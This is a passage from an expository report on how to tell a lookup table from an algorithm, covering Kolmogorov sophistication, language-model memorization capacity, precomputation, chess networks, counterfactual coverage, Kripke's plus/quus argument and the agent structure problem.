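The first model leaves out the rule. The third includes the random errors in the rule, although its total length is as short as the second's. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) defines a model as sufficient if its two-part description is nearly as short as the shortest program. The sophistication of the data is the length of the simplest sufficient model. Of these three, that is the second, at about 410 bits. For a grid of random answers, sophistication is close to zero, and almost all the length is in the second part of the description.

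A system can therefore be partly a table and partly an algorithm, but the proportions depend on what we count. Exceptions make up nearly four fifths of the damaged grid's description, but the rule alone gives the right answer for 99.2 percent of the cells. Engineers already build such mixtures on purpose. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (2025) describes structures that combine a predictive model with stored data so that they always return the correct value for a known input. In one case, the combination needed 0.053 bits per input, while a compressed structure without the model needed at least 0.99.

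A serious weakness of the theory is that its split between model and noise depends on which models we allow. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, shows that if any finite set may serve as a model, then nearly every string has a sufficient model with a very short description. Such a set is, roughly, a large block of strings from the list that an exhaustive search through short programs would produce, in the order the search finds them. For the damaged grid, a set like this would do as well as the second model in the table but have nothing to do with addition. The only exceptions are strings that carry a lot of information about which programs eventually stop, and Epstein argues that these do not occur in nature. He concludes that separating model from noise requires substantial limits on the models and on how people encode them. The figure of 410 bits assumes such limits,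 since the comparison covers only three models.

The method does better once somebody has fixed the class of models. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, 2004) proves that minimizing the two-part description selects the best explanation available at each level of complexity. A search can approach the best model step by step, but it can't approach the number that measures how well that model fits in the same way. Sophistication is also unstable, because it depends on how close to the shortest program counts as "nearly as short". *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that a small change in this allowance can change the result a great deal.

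A short rule can also be infeasible to find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret key into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from random digits. If such a generator filled the grid, the answers would have low Kolmogorov complexity, but a learner without the key could only memorize them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore consider only models that run within a time limit. They call the length of the best such model the data's epiplexity, and they estimate it from how a neural network's loss falls during training. They prove that a pseudorandom string has almost no epiplexity, so the generator's grid is a table for a learner with limited time.

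### The bound applied to language models

The instructions for running a language model are short compared with its weights, so the weights account for nearly all of its description length. Only part of that length is usable storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this part in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small GPT-type models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a trained model can encode them in fewer bits only if it has stored information about them. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Increasing the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower limits, because training may not find the weights that would store the most. Allen-Zhu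 and Li had earlier estimated 2 bits per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits. By Harwood's formula, a table of that size holds at most about 480 million pairs of distinct inputs and outputs. A tester can rule out such a table without asking that many questions. For example, the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999,999 would fill 2 × 10¹³ bits, at about 20 bits for each of the 10¹² answers, so the model has room for about one answer in 700. If it gets most of a random sample of a few hundred sums right, it can't be relying on separately stored answers.

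This estimate extends a measurement on small models to one several hundred times larger than any of them, but the conclusion holds even under a much more generous assumption. Morris and colleagues put the size of one such model at about 32 gigabytes, or 256 billion bits. Even if all those bits stored sums, the model would have room for only about one answer in 80. This bound is compatible with the model using either a general method of addition or a patchwork of partial rules.

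The same model's training text was 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times its estimated capacity. It cannot have stored all of this text word for word, although it may have stored some passages. In their own experiments with text, Morris and colleagues found that models stored details of individual samples until their capacity was full. With larger training sets, the models stored fewer such details and got better at predicting unseen text. One explanation they offer is that a model with no room to store examples separately has to share information between them.

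For small tasks, we often can't tell from a network's size whether it has learned an algorithm or stored a lookup table. The network that Janati and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 has 226,048 weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store the complete table of answers nine times. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a much lower capacity, about 0.785 bits per weight, in small transformers trained on random answers. At that rate, the network could still store the table twice.

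Song and Ye also trained networks of many sizes on half of the pairs for division modulo 113. Memorizing the training answers would take about 43,300 bits, and a table of all the answers would take twice that. The smallest networks that got nearly all the training and test pairs right had an estimated capacity slightly below 43,300 bits, so by this estimate they could not hold the full table. Somewhat larger networks had room to memorize the training answers, but they got the unseen pairs right without first memorizing the training answers.

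## Time, memory and precomputation as the criterion

Description length doesn't measure running time. The short program for division modulo 113 may have to try all 113 numbers before it finds the quotient, whereas a table gives the quotient in one step. Programmers often use precomputation to gain speed, working out answers in advance and storing them. This criterion distinguishes an algorithm, which takes time to work out each answer, from a table, which uses memory to store them.

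### Sums over a list of 1,000 numbers

Suppose a program holds a list of 1,000 numbers and has to find the sum of any consecutive stretch, such as positions 200 to 700. There are 500,500 such stretches, counting single numbers and the whole list. The program can add up each stretch on demand. It can also store running totals, starting with 0, then the first number, then the sum of the first two, and so on. The sum for positions 200 to 700 is then the total after position 700 minus the total after position 199. A third option is to store all 500,500 sums.

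| Method | Numbers stored | Most operations per answer | Answers that depend on one stored number | Stored numbers to update if one list entry changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add on demand | 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 to 250,500 | 1 |
| Running totals | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| All answers | 500,500 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 to 250,500 |

Only the full list of answers is a lookup table for this task. The running totals resemble one and must also be prepared in advance, but each total contributes to 1,000 different answers, so precomputation alone doesn't turn an algorithm into a table. The boundary isn't sharp, because a programmer could keep the running totals and also store the answers to the most common questions, adding as many as memory allows.

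The time saved by each stored number varies widely. Storing running totals takes one extra number and saves up to 998 operations per question, while storing every answer takes another 499,499 numbers and saves just one more operation. Running totals save so much because subtraction undoes addition. If the questions asked for the largest number in each stretch, running maxima would not be enough. One good method stores the largest number in every stretch whose length is a power of two, which takes 8,987 entries, and answers each question by comparing two overlapping stretches. In cryptography, Martin Hellman showed in 1980 that after one precomputation of about N steps, a search for one of N secret keys can be done with roughly N to the power 2/3 stored entries and as many steps.

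### Most functions have no shortcut

These savings depend on regularities in the task, and most functions have none. A Boolean function takes n binary digits and returns one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) that most Boolean functions need circuits with on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates.

Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, prove by counting that most functions need large circuits. A table for n binary inputs has 2ⁿ answers, each 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible functions. A circuit can be described by listing each gate's operation and the two sources of its inputs, and there are fewer than (6e²S)^(S+1) circuits with at most S gates, where e is about 2.718. Unless S is close to 2ⁿ/n, these circuits can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions.

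With 20 inputs, the table has 1,048,576 answers, and most functions need a circuit of about 50,000 gates. Describing that many gates and their connections takes about a million bits, as many as the table, so the circuit saves little or no space.

About 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for every function. *Separating Circuits* (2021) credits this matching upper bound to Lupanov in 1958. A naive circuit has a separate group of gates to recognize each input whose answer is 1, and it can take n × 2ⁿ gates, or about 21 million when n = 20. Lupanov's construction needs about 1/400 as many because it uses the same parts for many inputs. It works even if the answers are random, so a compact circuit with shared parts doesn't prove that the answers follow a rule.

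Shannon's argument shows that functions like addition, which have much smaller circuits, are rare, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular function is one of them.

### One program for every length, or one circuit for each

Computer scientists call computation uniform if one program handles inputs of every length, as a program for long addition does. In non-uniform computation, each input length can have its own circuit, or its own stored "advice" that a shared program reads. The advice can depend on the length of the input but not on the particular input.

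Non-uniform computation can answer questions that no single program can. For example, the advice for inputs of length n could be one bit recording whether the nth computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out for every n, but each bit exists, and a circuit with the right bit built in gives the right answer. These bits form a table with one entry for each input length, and no general method can fill it in.

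Fixing the input length does not turn an ordinary program into a table. Beame and Sabharwal cite a theorem by Pippenger and Fischer that turns any program running for T steps into a circuit with on the order of T × log T gates. Like loop unrolling, this writes out the program's steps without listing all the answers.

A neural network with a bounded context, meaning a limit on how much text it can process at once, resembles a non-uniform circuit. It has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length, and its weights are like advice, set by training before the network receives any input. The resemblance is imperfect because advice for different lengths can be unrelated, while a transformer uses the same weights at every position and for every length up to its limit. A model that writes out intermediate steps and uses them as further input also runs a kind of loop, which makes it more like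 a uniform program, at least until the context is full.

### Exponential and polynomial growth

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a conversation table like Block's to show that a program with the right replies exists in principle. People decide that someone is conscious after a short exchange, so he limits the conversation to a generous 10²⁰ bits. This makes the table finite, though nobody could build it.

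Aaronson uses this against the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. To claim that no computer could pass the Turing Test, Penrose has to argue about resources, for example that any program that passes needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and in 2011 he saw little hope of proving it.

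On this account, a lookup table differs from a practical program in how fast the time or memory it needs grows with the input length n. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of n, such as n². Under exponential growth, each extra unit of length multiplies the requirement, so a table of all n-bit conversations doubles in size with every bit. Aaronson considers the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth more useful than the one between n and 2n steps, which depends too much on the details of the machine. He also considers it more useful than the distinction between finite and infinite, which leaves out things people care about, such as whether finding a solution is harder than checking one.

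Some critics of Searle's Chinese Room argue that a program small enough to exist would have to contain concepts and ways of reasoning, which the giant lookup table lacks. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to make it a criterion for sentience.

His distinction must be narrowed to memory if it is to serve as a test for tables. A program can look for a proof of n symbols by trying all 2ⁿ possible strings. It takes exponential time but stores almost nothing, so it is an algorithm, like the trial-and-error program for division. The conversation table, by contrast, answers quickly but needs exponential storage.

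A more serious difficulty is that growth rates describe what happens as n increases without limit, but a Turing Test conversation has a limit. Aaronson says in a footnote that it may not make sense to extend the test indefinitely, because human conversational capacity is finite. To whatever extent it does make sense, he wants to know whether the resources needed to pass grow polynomially or exponentially. If the test can't be extended, there is no growth rate, and the table and the program differ only in their actual sizes.

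Addition modulo 113 has the same problem, because its table has a fixed 12,769 cells. To get a growth rate, we have to place the task in a family of larger ones. If the modulus grows, each extra digit in it multiplies the size of the table by about 100, while the line of Python gets a few characters longer. If the modulus stays at 113 but the program adds more numbers, each extra number multiplies the size of the table by 113. In both families, the table grows exponentially with the length of the input. But someone could also invent a family in which the larger tasks ignore the extra digits, and the same table would work for all of them.

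So the criterion applies to a way of handling a family of tasks, and somebody has to choose the family. Aaronson treats knowledge similarly. A person may know at once that 43 × 37 is 1,591 without knowing the prime factors of 1,591, though the two facts have the same content. He suggests asking which infinite families of questions someone can answer quickly. People can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring.

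The footnote doesn't rule out comparing sizes below the limit. The judge's second remark multiplies the size of McDermott's conversation table by as much as the fiftieth does, while a loop needs no new lines for either. These facts are about finite machines, so we can check them without considering infinitely long conversations. Actual sizes also matter because a growth rate can mislead over a limited range. Aaronson concedes that 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far better in practice than n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the exponential algorithm takes fewer steps until n reaches about 31 trillion.

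### Training as precomputation

Training a network takes a lot of computation before anyone uses it, and in chess this can replace explicit search during play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, estimate the value of every legal move. At a twentieth of a second per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of computing time. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. It plays by scoring each legal move and choosing the best, without explicit search.

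The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. Against other programs it was rated 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. The network can't be retrieving stored estimates, because they take up about 107 billion bits even when rounded to the 128 grades used in training. It could store only about a billion bits at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in language models. In one test, only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, but the network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles.

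More computation during play still helps. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the network that proposes moves in another engine, Leela Chess Zero, had a rating of 2292 on its own, while the full engine reached 2858 with 400 rounds of search per move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how Leela's training stores the results of search in the network's weights. The engine plays against itself using search, and the network learns to predict which moves the search favoured.

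They see a parallel in language models that reason in writing. The model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, and further training on the successful chains stores some of the results in its weights. Writing out the steps also uses time in place of storage, because the model runs its layers once for every token it writes. If it writes down a running total while adding twenty numbers, its weights only have to handle one addition at a time, and the text holds the intermediate result.

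### Do chess networks search?

A program could play chess from a table of positions or by brute-force search with almost no stored knowledge. Leela's network is far from both extremes. It has 109 million weights, far too few to list every chess position, and it passes each position through the same 15 layers, so it cannot use more computation on a hard one.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network considers future moves within those layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, they replaced the network's internal values at one square with values from a slightly altered position. The square where the player would move after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing its values in one middle layer weakened the network's preference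 for the right move by an average equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 percent. For the most sensitive ordinary square, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent. A simple model trained on the internal values also predicted the player's later move with 92 percent accuracy.

These results are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move. But they concern only the best line of play, and a search would also compare alternatives. In an online discussion, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a sceptic argues that any network that solves such puzzles must contain this information, and asks how it got there. The network may have learned that a certain knight move tends to work when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook is ready to attack along the edge. The reply is that there are many stages between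 recognising a pattern and looking ahead. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares, or reuse one mechanism for similar patterns elsewhere on the board. The first would be close to an entry in a lookup table, and each wider reuse would make the mechanism more general.

Sandmann and colleagues found that both kinds of processing can be present in the same network and favour different moves. They read off the move each layer of Leela's network would choose and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still working in these puzzles. But later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and many of the solutions were sacrifices. When the researchers adjusted the internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of these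 puzzles. Enough search during play also solved them.

A network's learned patterns may also be useful over a narrower range than the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network like that of Ruoss and colleagues on positions without extra promoted pieces, then tested it on boards with as many as 15 white knights. It still made legal moves 90.2 percent of the time, but only 13.8 percent of its moves were among Stockfish's ten best, compared with 94.2 percent in ordinary positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that language models also played decently in positions like those they had probably met in training but generalized poorly beyond them.

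Leela's network does some look-ahead, but learned preferences can override it, and the fixed number of layers limits how far ahead the network can look. So the evidence doesn't support calling these networks either search programs or tables.

### A lookup table built into a language model

Engineers can also give a network an explicit table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe one such design, Engram, from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that language models waste computation on fixed phrases. In one earlier analysis, a model needed six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as the name of a particular person, though a table could have supplied that information directly.

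Engram handles each token in four steps:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after merging variants such as capitalized and lower-case forms.
2. A fixed formula, known as a hash function, converts each sequence into a row number. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows some 10¹⁵ sequences of three, too many for a row each, so different sequences sometimes share a row. Eight separate formulas for each length make it unlikely that two sequences share all their rows.
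3. The rows contain lists of numbers learned in training. The network compares these with its current internal state and multiplies them by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if they don't fit the context.
4. It adds the result to its internal state and carries on with its normal calculation.

By this report's definition, Engram is not a lookup table for the model's answers. Changing one row can affect every text that contains a matching phrase, and later layers still have to turn the row into an answer.

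The comparison model was a mixture of experts, which has many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of weights and the amount of computation fixed, and varied how they split the spare capacity between sub-networks and the table. The model did best when the table got 20 to 25 percent of that capacity. In the larger of two settings, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving the table too much made the model worse, because that left too little capacity for calculations that depend on context.

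Cheng and colleagues then trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on 262 billion tokens. In one, a table of 5.7 billion weights replaced 17 of the 72 sub-networks that the model chooses between. The model with the table scored 50.7 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 48.8 percent for the other model, and 60.4 percent on the exam questions of MMLU, compared with 57.4. The gain was larger on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, at 55.9 percent compared with 50.9. They attribute this to the early layers having less work to do. The internal state at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled the state at about layer 12 of the other, so the stored phrases seem to have left more layers free for reasoning.

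When the researchers switched off the table's output in the trained model, the model kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score but 93 percent of its score on C3, a reading test whose answers depend on a supplied text. Some of the loss may occur because the network was not trained to run without the table, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between the tests.

The table also adds very little running time. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layer is still running. Adding a table of 100 billion weights to a model with 8 billion slowed it by 2.8 percent.

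## Counterfactual coverage as the criterion

Janati and colleagues' table of 3,830 sums modulo 113 gives the right answer for every sum it stores, but it would get nearly all the others wrong. By the criterion of counterfactual coverage, a system computes a function f over a domain D if it would answer f(x) when given any input x in D, including inputs nobody actually tries.

A count of past successes depends too much on which questions people happened to ask. Suppose a printer prints 17, then 77, then 4, whatever anyone types. A user who types 60 + 70, 100 + 90 and 2 + 2 gets three correct answers modulo 113. But the printer would have printed the same numbers for any other questions, so it does not compute addition. The criterion excludes the printer and the partial table, but not a complete table such as Block's, which by stipulation has a reply to every remark a judge could make within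 the hour.

### What it takes to implement a computation

Counterfactuals also matter in deciding whether a physical object runs a given program. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite-state machine that takes no inputs. His example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Because a rock's exact physical condition is never the same twice, Putnam can divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages and label the first, third, fifth and seventh A and the others B. With these labels, the rock goes through the machine's sequence, ABABABA.

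Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that this labelling of the rock's conditions matches only one run of the machine. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go from a condition labelled A to one labelled B however it had reached A, but slightly different surroundings could have led it to a different condition. If the machine has states that it does not enter on this run, the rock also needs conditions that correspond to those states, and from them it would have to change as the machine would.

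Chalmers then shows that even this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Any system with a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays where someone sets it) implements every finite-state machine without inputs. Machines with inputs are harder to implement, but a system that has a dial and records everything it receives implements every finite-state machine that gives the same outputs as it does after every sequence of inputs. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. With a dial and a recorder attached, the first machine implements the second.

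The same loophole applies to lookup tables. A program that tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even needs only two states. The 14-entry list that does this for up to three digits has a separate state for each sequence, but we can label each sequence odd or even by its number of ones. Adding a 1 then switches the label, and adding a 0 keeps it. The list therefore implements the two-state machine, except that it can't take a fourth digit. Chalmers thinks Block's table may qualify too, if we excuse its failure when the time runs out, and he asks whether a person with a finite lifetime is any better off.

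Chalmers's solution is to describe machines whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the machine's rules specify. An object could still meet these conditions trivially if every part recorded the condition of all the parts. But with three parts, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, which is impossible for any real object. To exclude such cases in principle as well, he suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, rather than a long list of separate cases. He leaves open how to define "uniform". This kind of requirement goes beyond coverage because it concerns how a system gets its answers.

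### Plus and quus

The criterion also assumes that somebody has specified f and D. Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents a well-known argument that a system's past answers cannot settle which function it is. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the argument concerns someone who has only ever added small numbers, and who now answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

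x quus y = x + y if x and y are both smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If all the earlier numbers were smaller than 57, the person's answers fit quus as well as plus, so the sceptic claims that the right answer now is 5. The answers also fit addition modulo 113, which would make the right answer 12.

Kripke asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. One reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125, not 5, if asked, even if nobody ever asked. This reply applies counterfactual coverage to people, and it works well for machines within their range. If a calculator would display 125 for this sum, it does not compute quus over any domain that includes the sum, even if nobody ever enters it.

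The sceptic objects that a person's dispositions are finite too. Kripke describes a function that equals addition for numbers small enough for the person to add in a lifetime and gives 5 for all others. Every answer the person would ever give fits both this function and addition. Similarly, a calculator's outputs fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for numbers too long for the display.

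An obvious response is to ask what the person would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited life and memory. Kripke considers two ways of specifying these conditions and rejects both. If the conditions are physical, such as a brain stuffed with enough extra matter, nobody knows what would happen. The person might go insane or start to follow a quus-like rule. If the conditions are instead that the person can carry out their intentions, the answer presupposes an intention to add, which is what the dispositions were supposed to explain.

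Blackburn, Horwich and Warren, among others, have defended dispositional accounts. One possible defence is to break addition into steps. Adding a column takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. Dispositions for those cases, and a disposition to move one column to the left each time, determine a sum for numbers of any length. Kripke's sceptic would reinterpret these steps too, just as he reinterprets counting by suggesting that the person always meant "quount" by "count".

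That is a problem about what people mean. With a machine, we can test all 200 cases and look at how it moves between columns. But to say what it would do with longer numbers, we have to decide which changes would only give it more room and which would turn it into a different machine. Raising the limit on the odd-or-even loop clearly just gives it more room, but there is no such change for the 14-entry list. Coverage beyond a machine's capacity therefore separates an algorithm from a table, but only for someone who knows how the machine works. Block made the same point about idealizing people.

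### Mistakes

People are disposed to make some mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If the speaker's dispositions determine which function is being computed, these answers are not mistakes, because the speaker is perfectly computing a function other than addition. Kripke objects more generally that dispositions only describe what people will say, whereas a rule determines what they ought to say.

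Strict coverage has the same odd consequence for machines. The modulo 113 grid with 100 wrong cells does not compute addition, but it completely covers the function its own cells define. Engineers avoid the problem by naming the intended function in advance. They can then accept incomplete coverage, such as 99.2 percent of the cells.

The percentage depends on how often they expect each input to come up, and a test on a sample can miss rare errors. A tester who picks 300 cells of the damaged grid at random has about a 9 percent chance of missing all 100 wrong ones.

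Some errors come from interference rather than from the procedure, as when a calculator's battery runs low. Linguists distinguish competence, the rule a speaker has mastered, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with limited memory and attention. To attribute an error to performance, we need evidence that the procedure would have given the right answer without interference.

### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

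The agent structure problem is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the inner structure of one. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, describes the behaviour as robustly steering distant parts of the world into a small range of states. The structure consists of a model of the world and a search process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. The two should be largely separate modules. Wentworth does not accept a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had this structure.

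The word "robustly" introduces counterfactuals. One commenter on the post imagined a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses a security flaw to take over many other computers. This computer affects distant parts of the world without a model or a plan. Another commenter replied that its method works only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas an agent could find a different one.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, adds a third component, a representation of the agent's values, and identifies the lookup table as an obvious obstacle. A policy is whatever determines a system's actions. Any policy that performs well could have a matching table, which would do equally well without modelling or planning anything. This is why, as *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes, tables often come up as a counterexample in discussions of the problem. Altair proposes excluding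 them by either limiting the policy's description length or enlarging the class of environments until the table runs out of entries.

Showing that a policy is not a lookup table would not be enough to show that it is an agent. Altair points out that a policy of always keeping to the left wall will reach the exit of a maze without loops. This policy is a general algorithm because it works in mazes of any size, but it has no model of the maze.

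Another comment under Wentworth's post describes a program that plans without storing its overall view of the world. The program samples several possible models, adjusts its plan slightly for each, gives more weight to the better models, and repeats. The commenter argues that it should reach the same plan as a program with separate modules, though usually with more computation.

### Tables in a growing world

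In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Cross (2026) proves a theorem about enlarging the environment, using a series of finite environments, each containing the one before. A policy's performance in an environment is its chance of success summed over every pair of goal and starting point. One policy is more robust than another if its performance grows faster as the environments get larger. Because a finite table cannot list every input, Cross gives it a default action for the rest.

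In a small example, each junction in a corridor has a sign pointing left or right, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. The first environment has the two corridors with one junction, and each later environment adds all the corridors with one more junction. The table stores the correct turn at every junction of every corridor with up to 10 junctions, which takes 18,434 entries. Where it has no entry, the default is to turn left.

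| Most junctions | Corridors | Completed by always turning left | Completed by the table | Completed by following the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 10 | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| 11 | 4,094 | 11 | 2,047 | 4,094 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 20 | 2,056 | 2,097,150 |

The proof that a table can never be more robust than its own default has three steps:

1. Only a finite number of combinations of goal and starting point appear anywhere in the table. Call this number c. Even if the policy succeeds with all of them, they add at most c to its performance.
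2. The policy's input always includes the goal and the whole history, back to the starting point. With any other combination, no entry ever matches, so the policy takes the default action every time and does exactly as well as the default alone.
3. In every environment, the table's performance is therefore at most c plus the performance of the default. Since c stays the same as the environments grow, only the default can add to the total in the long run.

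In the corridors, c is 2,046, and the default adds one success for each new length.

A policy that is more robust than every default therefore can't be a lookup table. Cross applies this to a policy that runs on a finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and takes the action attached to the state in which it stops. If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, the remaining inputs would form a finite list, and the policy would be a table with a default. So at least two actions must each have infinitely many inputs leading to them.

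Any input with more symbols than the machine has states takes it back to a state it has already visited, and so around a loop. Suppose that the machine had only one loop, with the same action attached to every state in it. It could never leave that loop, because with finitely many states it would eventually have to enter another. Every long input would then lead to the same action, and only finitely many short inputs would be left for the others. The machine must therefore have at least two distinct loops. (A single ring of states with different actions attached counts as two.)

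The policy that follows the signs needs only two states, "the last sign pointed left" and "the last sign pointed right". Each has a loop, because another sign of the same kind keeps the machine in the same state. The machine for a table is a tree with a separate end point for each entry. Its only loop is at a final state that handles all longer inputs by giving the default action. Cross reports a similar result for pushdown automata, which add a simple form of unlimited memory.

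The theorem applies to fewer cases than it might seem. A program that says whether a string has an odd or even number of ones can be right every time, but always answering "even" is right half the time. Both totals grow at the same rate, so the program does not count as more robust. (The argument about loops still applies to it, because both answers have infinitely many inputs.)

The structure the theorem guarantees can also be very slight. Suppose turning left always leads towards a crossroads, and the only way out from there is to the right. Always turning left never works, and always turning right works only from the crossroads. A policy that turns right at the crossroads and left everywhere else succeeds from every starting point, so it is more robust than either default. It amounts to one stored exception, but it isn't a lookup table by Cross's definition because infinitely many histories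 end at the crossroads and share that exception. Cross accepts that two loops are far from being an agent.

### What good performance reveals about the world

A policy that performs well also carries information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their environment has n states, and in each one the policy can take any of m actions, which lead to other states with fixed probabilities. They prove that an observer who knows nothing about these probabilities gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment by learning which policy earns the most reward, as long as the reward is not the same in every state.

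The number comes from counting the ways to choose one action for each state, of which there are mⁿ. Swapping the action labels turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of what they were. With three states and two actions, there are eight policies and the observer gains 3 bits, although a full description of the environment takes 12 separate probabilities.

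A table that stores one action for each state also takes n log₂ m bits, so it contains all the information the theorem requires. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of any inner model. Their result covers only optimal policies that always take the same action in the same state.

An observer can learn more from a policy that can pursue many goals. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that if the range of goals is wide enough, an observer can recover approximate values for all the environment's probabilities. For example, a goal can require the policy to bet on whether an action will lead to a certain state at most k times in 100 attempts, or more often than that. If the policy switches to betting on "at most k" when k reaches 70, the probability must be about 0.7. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*,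 extends the result to policies that choose partly at random and to environments that they can only partly observe. In some cases, such as when all states look the same to the policy, its best actions may not depend on the probabilities, and then nobody can recover them.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that any agent that does well on average needs a certain kind of memory. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a clear favourite, the agent must be in different internal states after them. A lookup table meets this condition easily because it has a separate entry for every history, but it also makes many distinctions that the bets do not require. Nayebi also proves that if two agents make no unnecessary distinctions and their average losses approach zero, they must sort the tested histories into the same groups. Good performance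 therefore determines some internal structure, if we also assume that the agent makes no unnecessary distinctions.

Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. The choice of domain therefore limits how much structure we can infer from good performance.

### Finite, growing and infinite domains

If a system covers a finite domain completely, we can infer little about its structure unless we also know the system's size. Storing every turn in the corridors of up to 20 junctions would take 39,845,890 entries. A policy with a million bits of storage that gets through all of those corridors can't be storing each turn separately.

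When the domain grows, a tester who moves up one size at a time can never rule out a table that ends just beyond the last test. The tester can do better by fixing the program's length first and then choosing sizes at which a table of that length would have to rely on its default. If the program succeeds where the default would fail, it isn't a table.

Requiring correct answers across an infinite domain rules out every finite table, even one with a default answer, as long as at least two answers are each correct for infinitely many inputs. But no physical machine has such complete coverage, and no series of tests could establish it. We can credit a machine with it only by assuming that the machine would continue in the same way with more time and memory, and we must already know how the machine works to justify that assumption.

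## Extrapolation beyond the training data as the criterion

Nobody can test a system on every input in an infinite domain, so researchers usually train it on one range of inputs and test it on another. A table of the training examples has no entries in the new range, so correct answers there suggest that the system follows a rule. But the test conflates whether the system follows a rule at all with whether it follows the rule the tester had in mind.

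### Two rules for the same five points

Suppose a system has learned to answer each of the numbers 1 to 5 with the same number. Two formulas fit these examples:

y = x

y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

For each input from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the formulas agree. At 6 the product is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, so the second formula gives 126. Both formulas are short algorithms that give an answer for every number.

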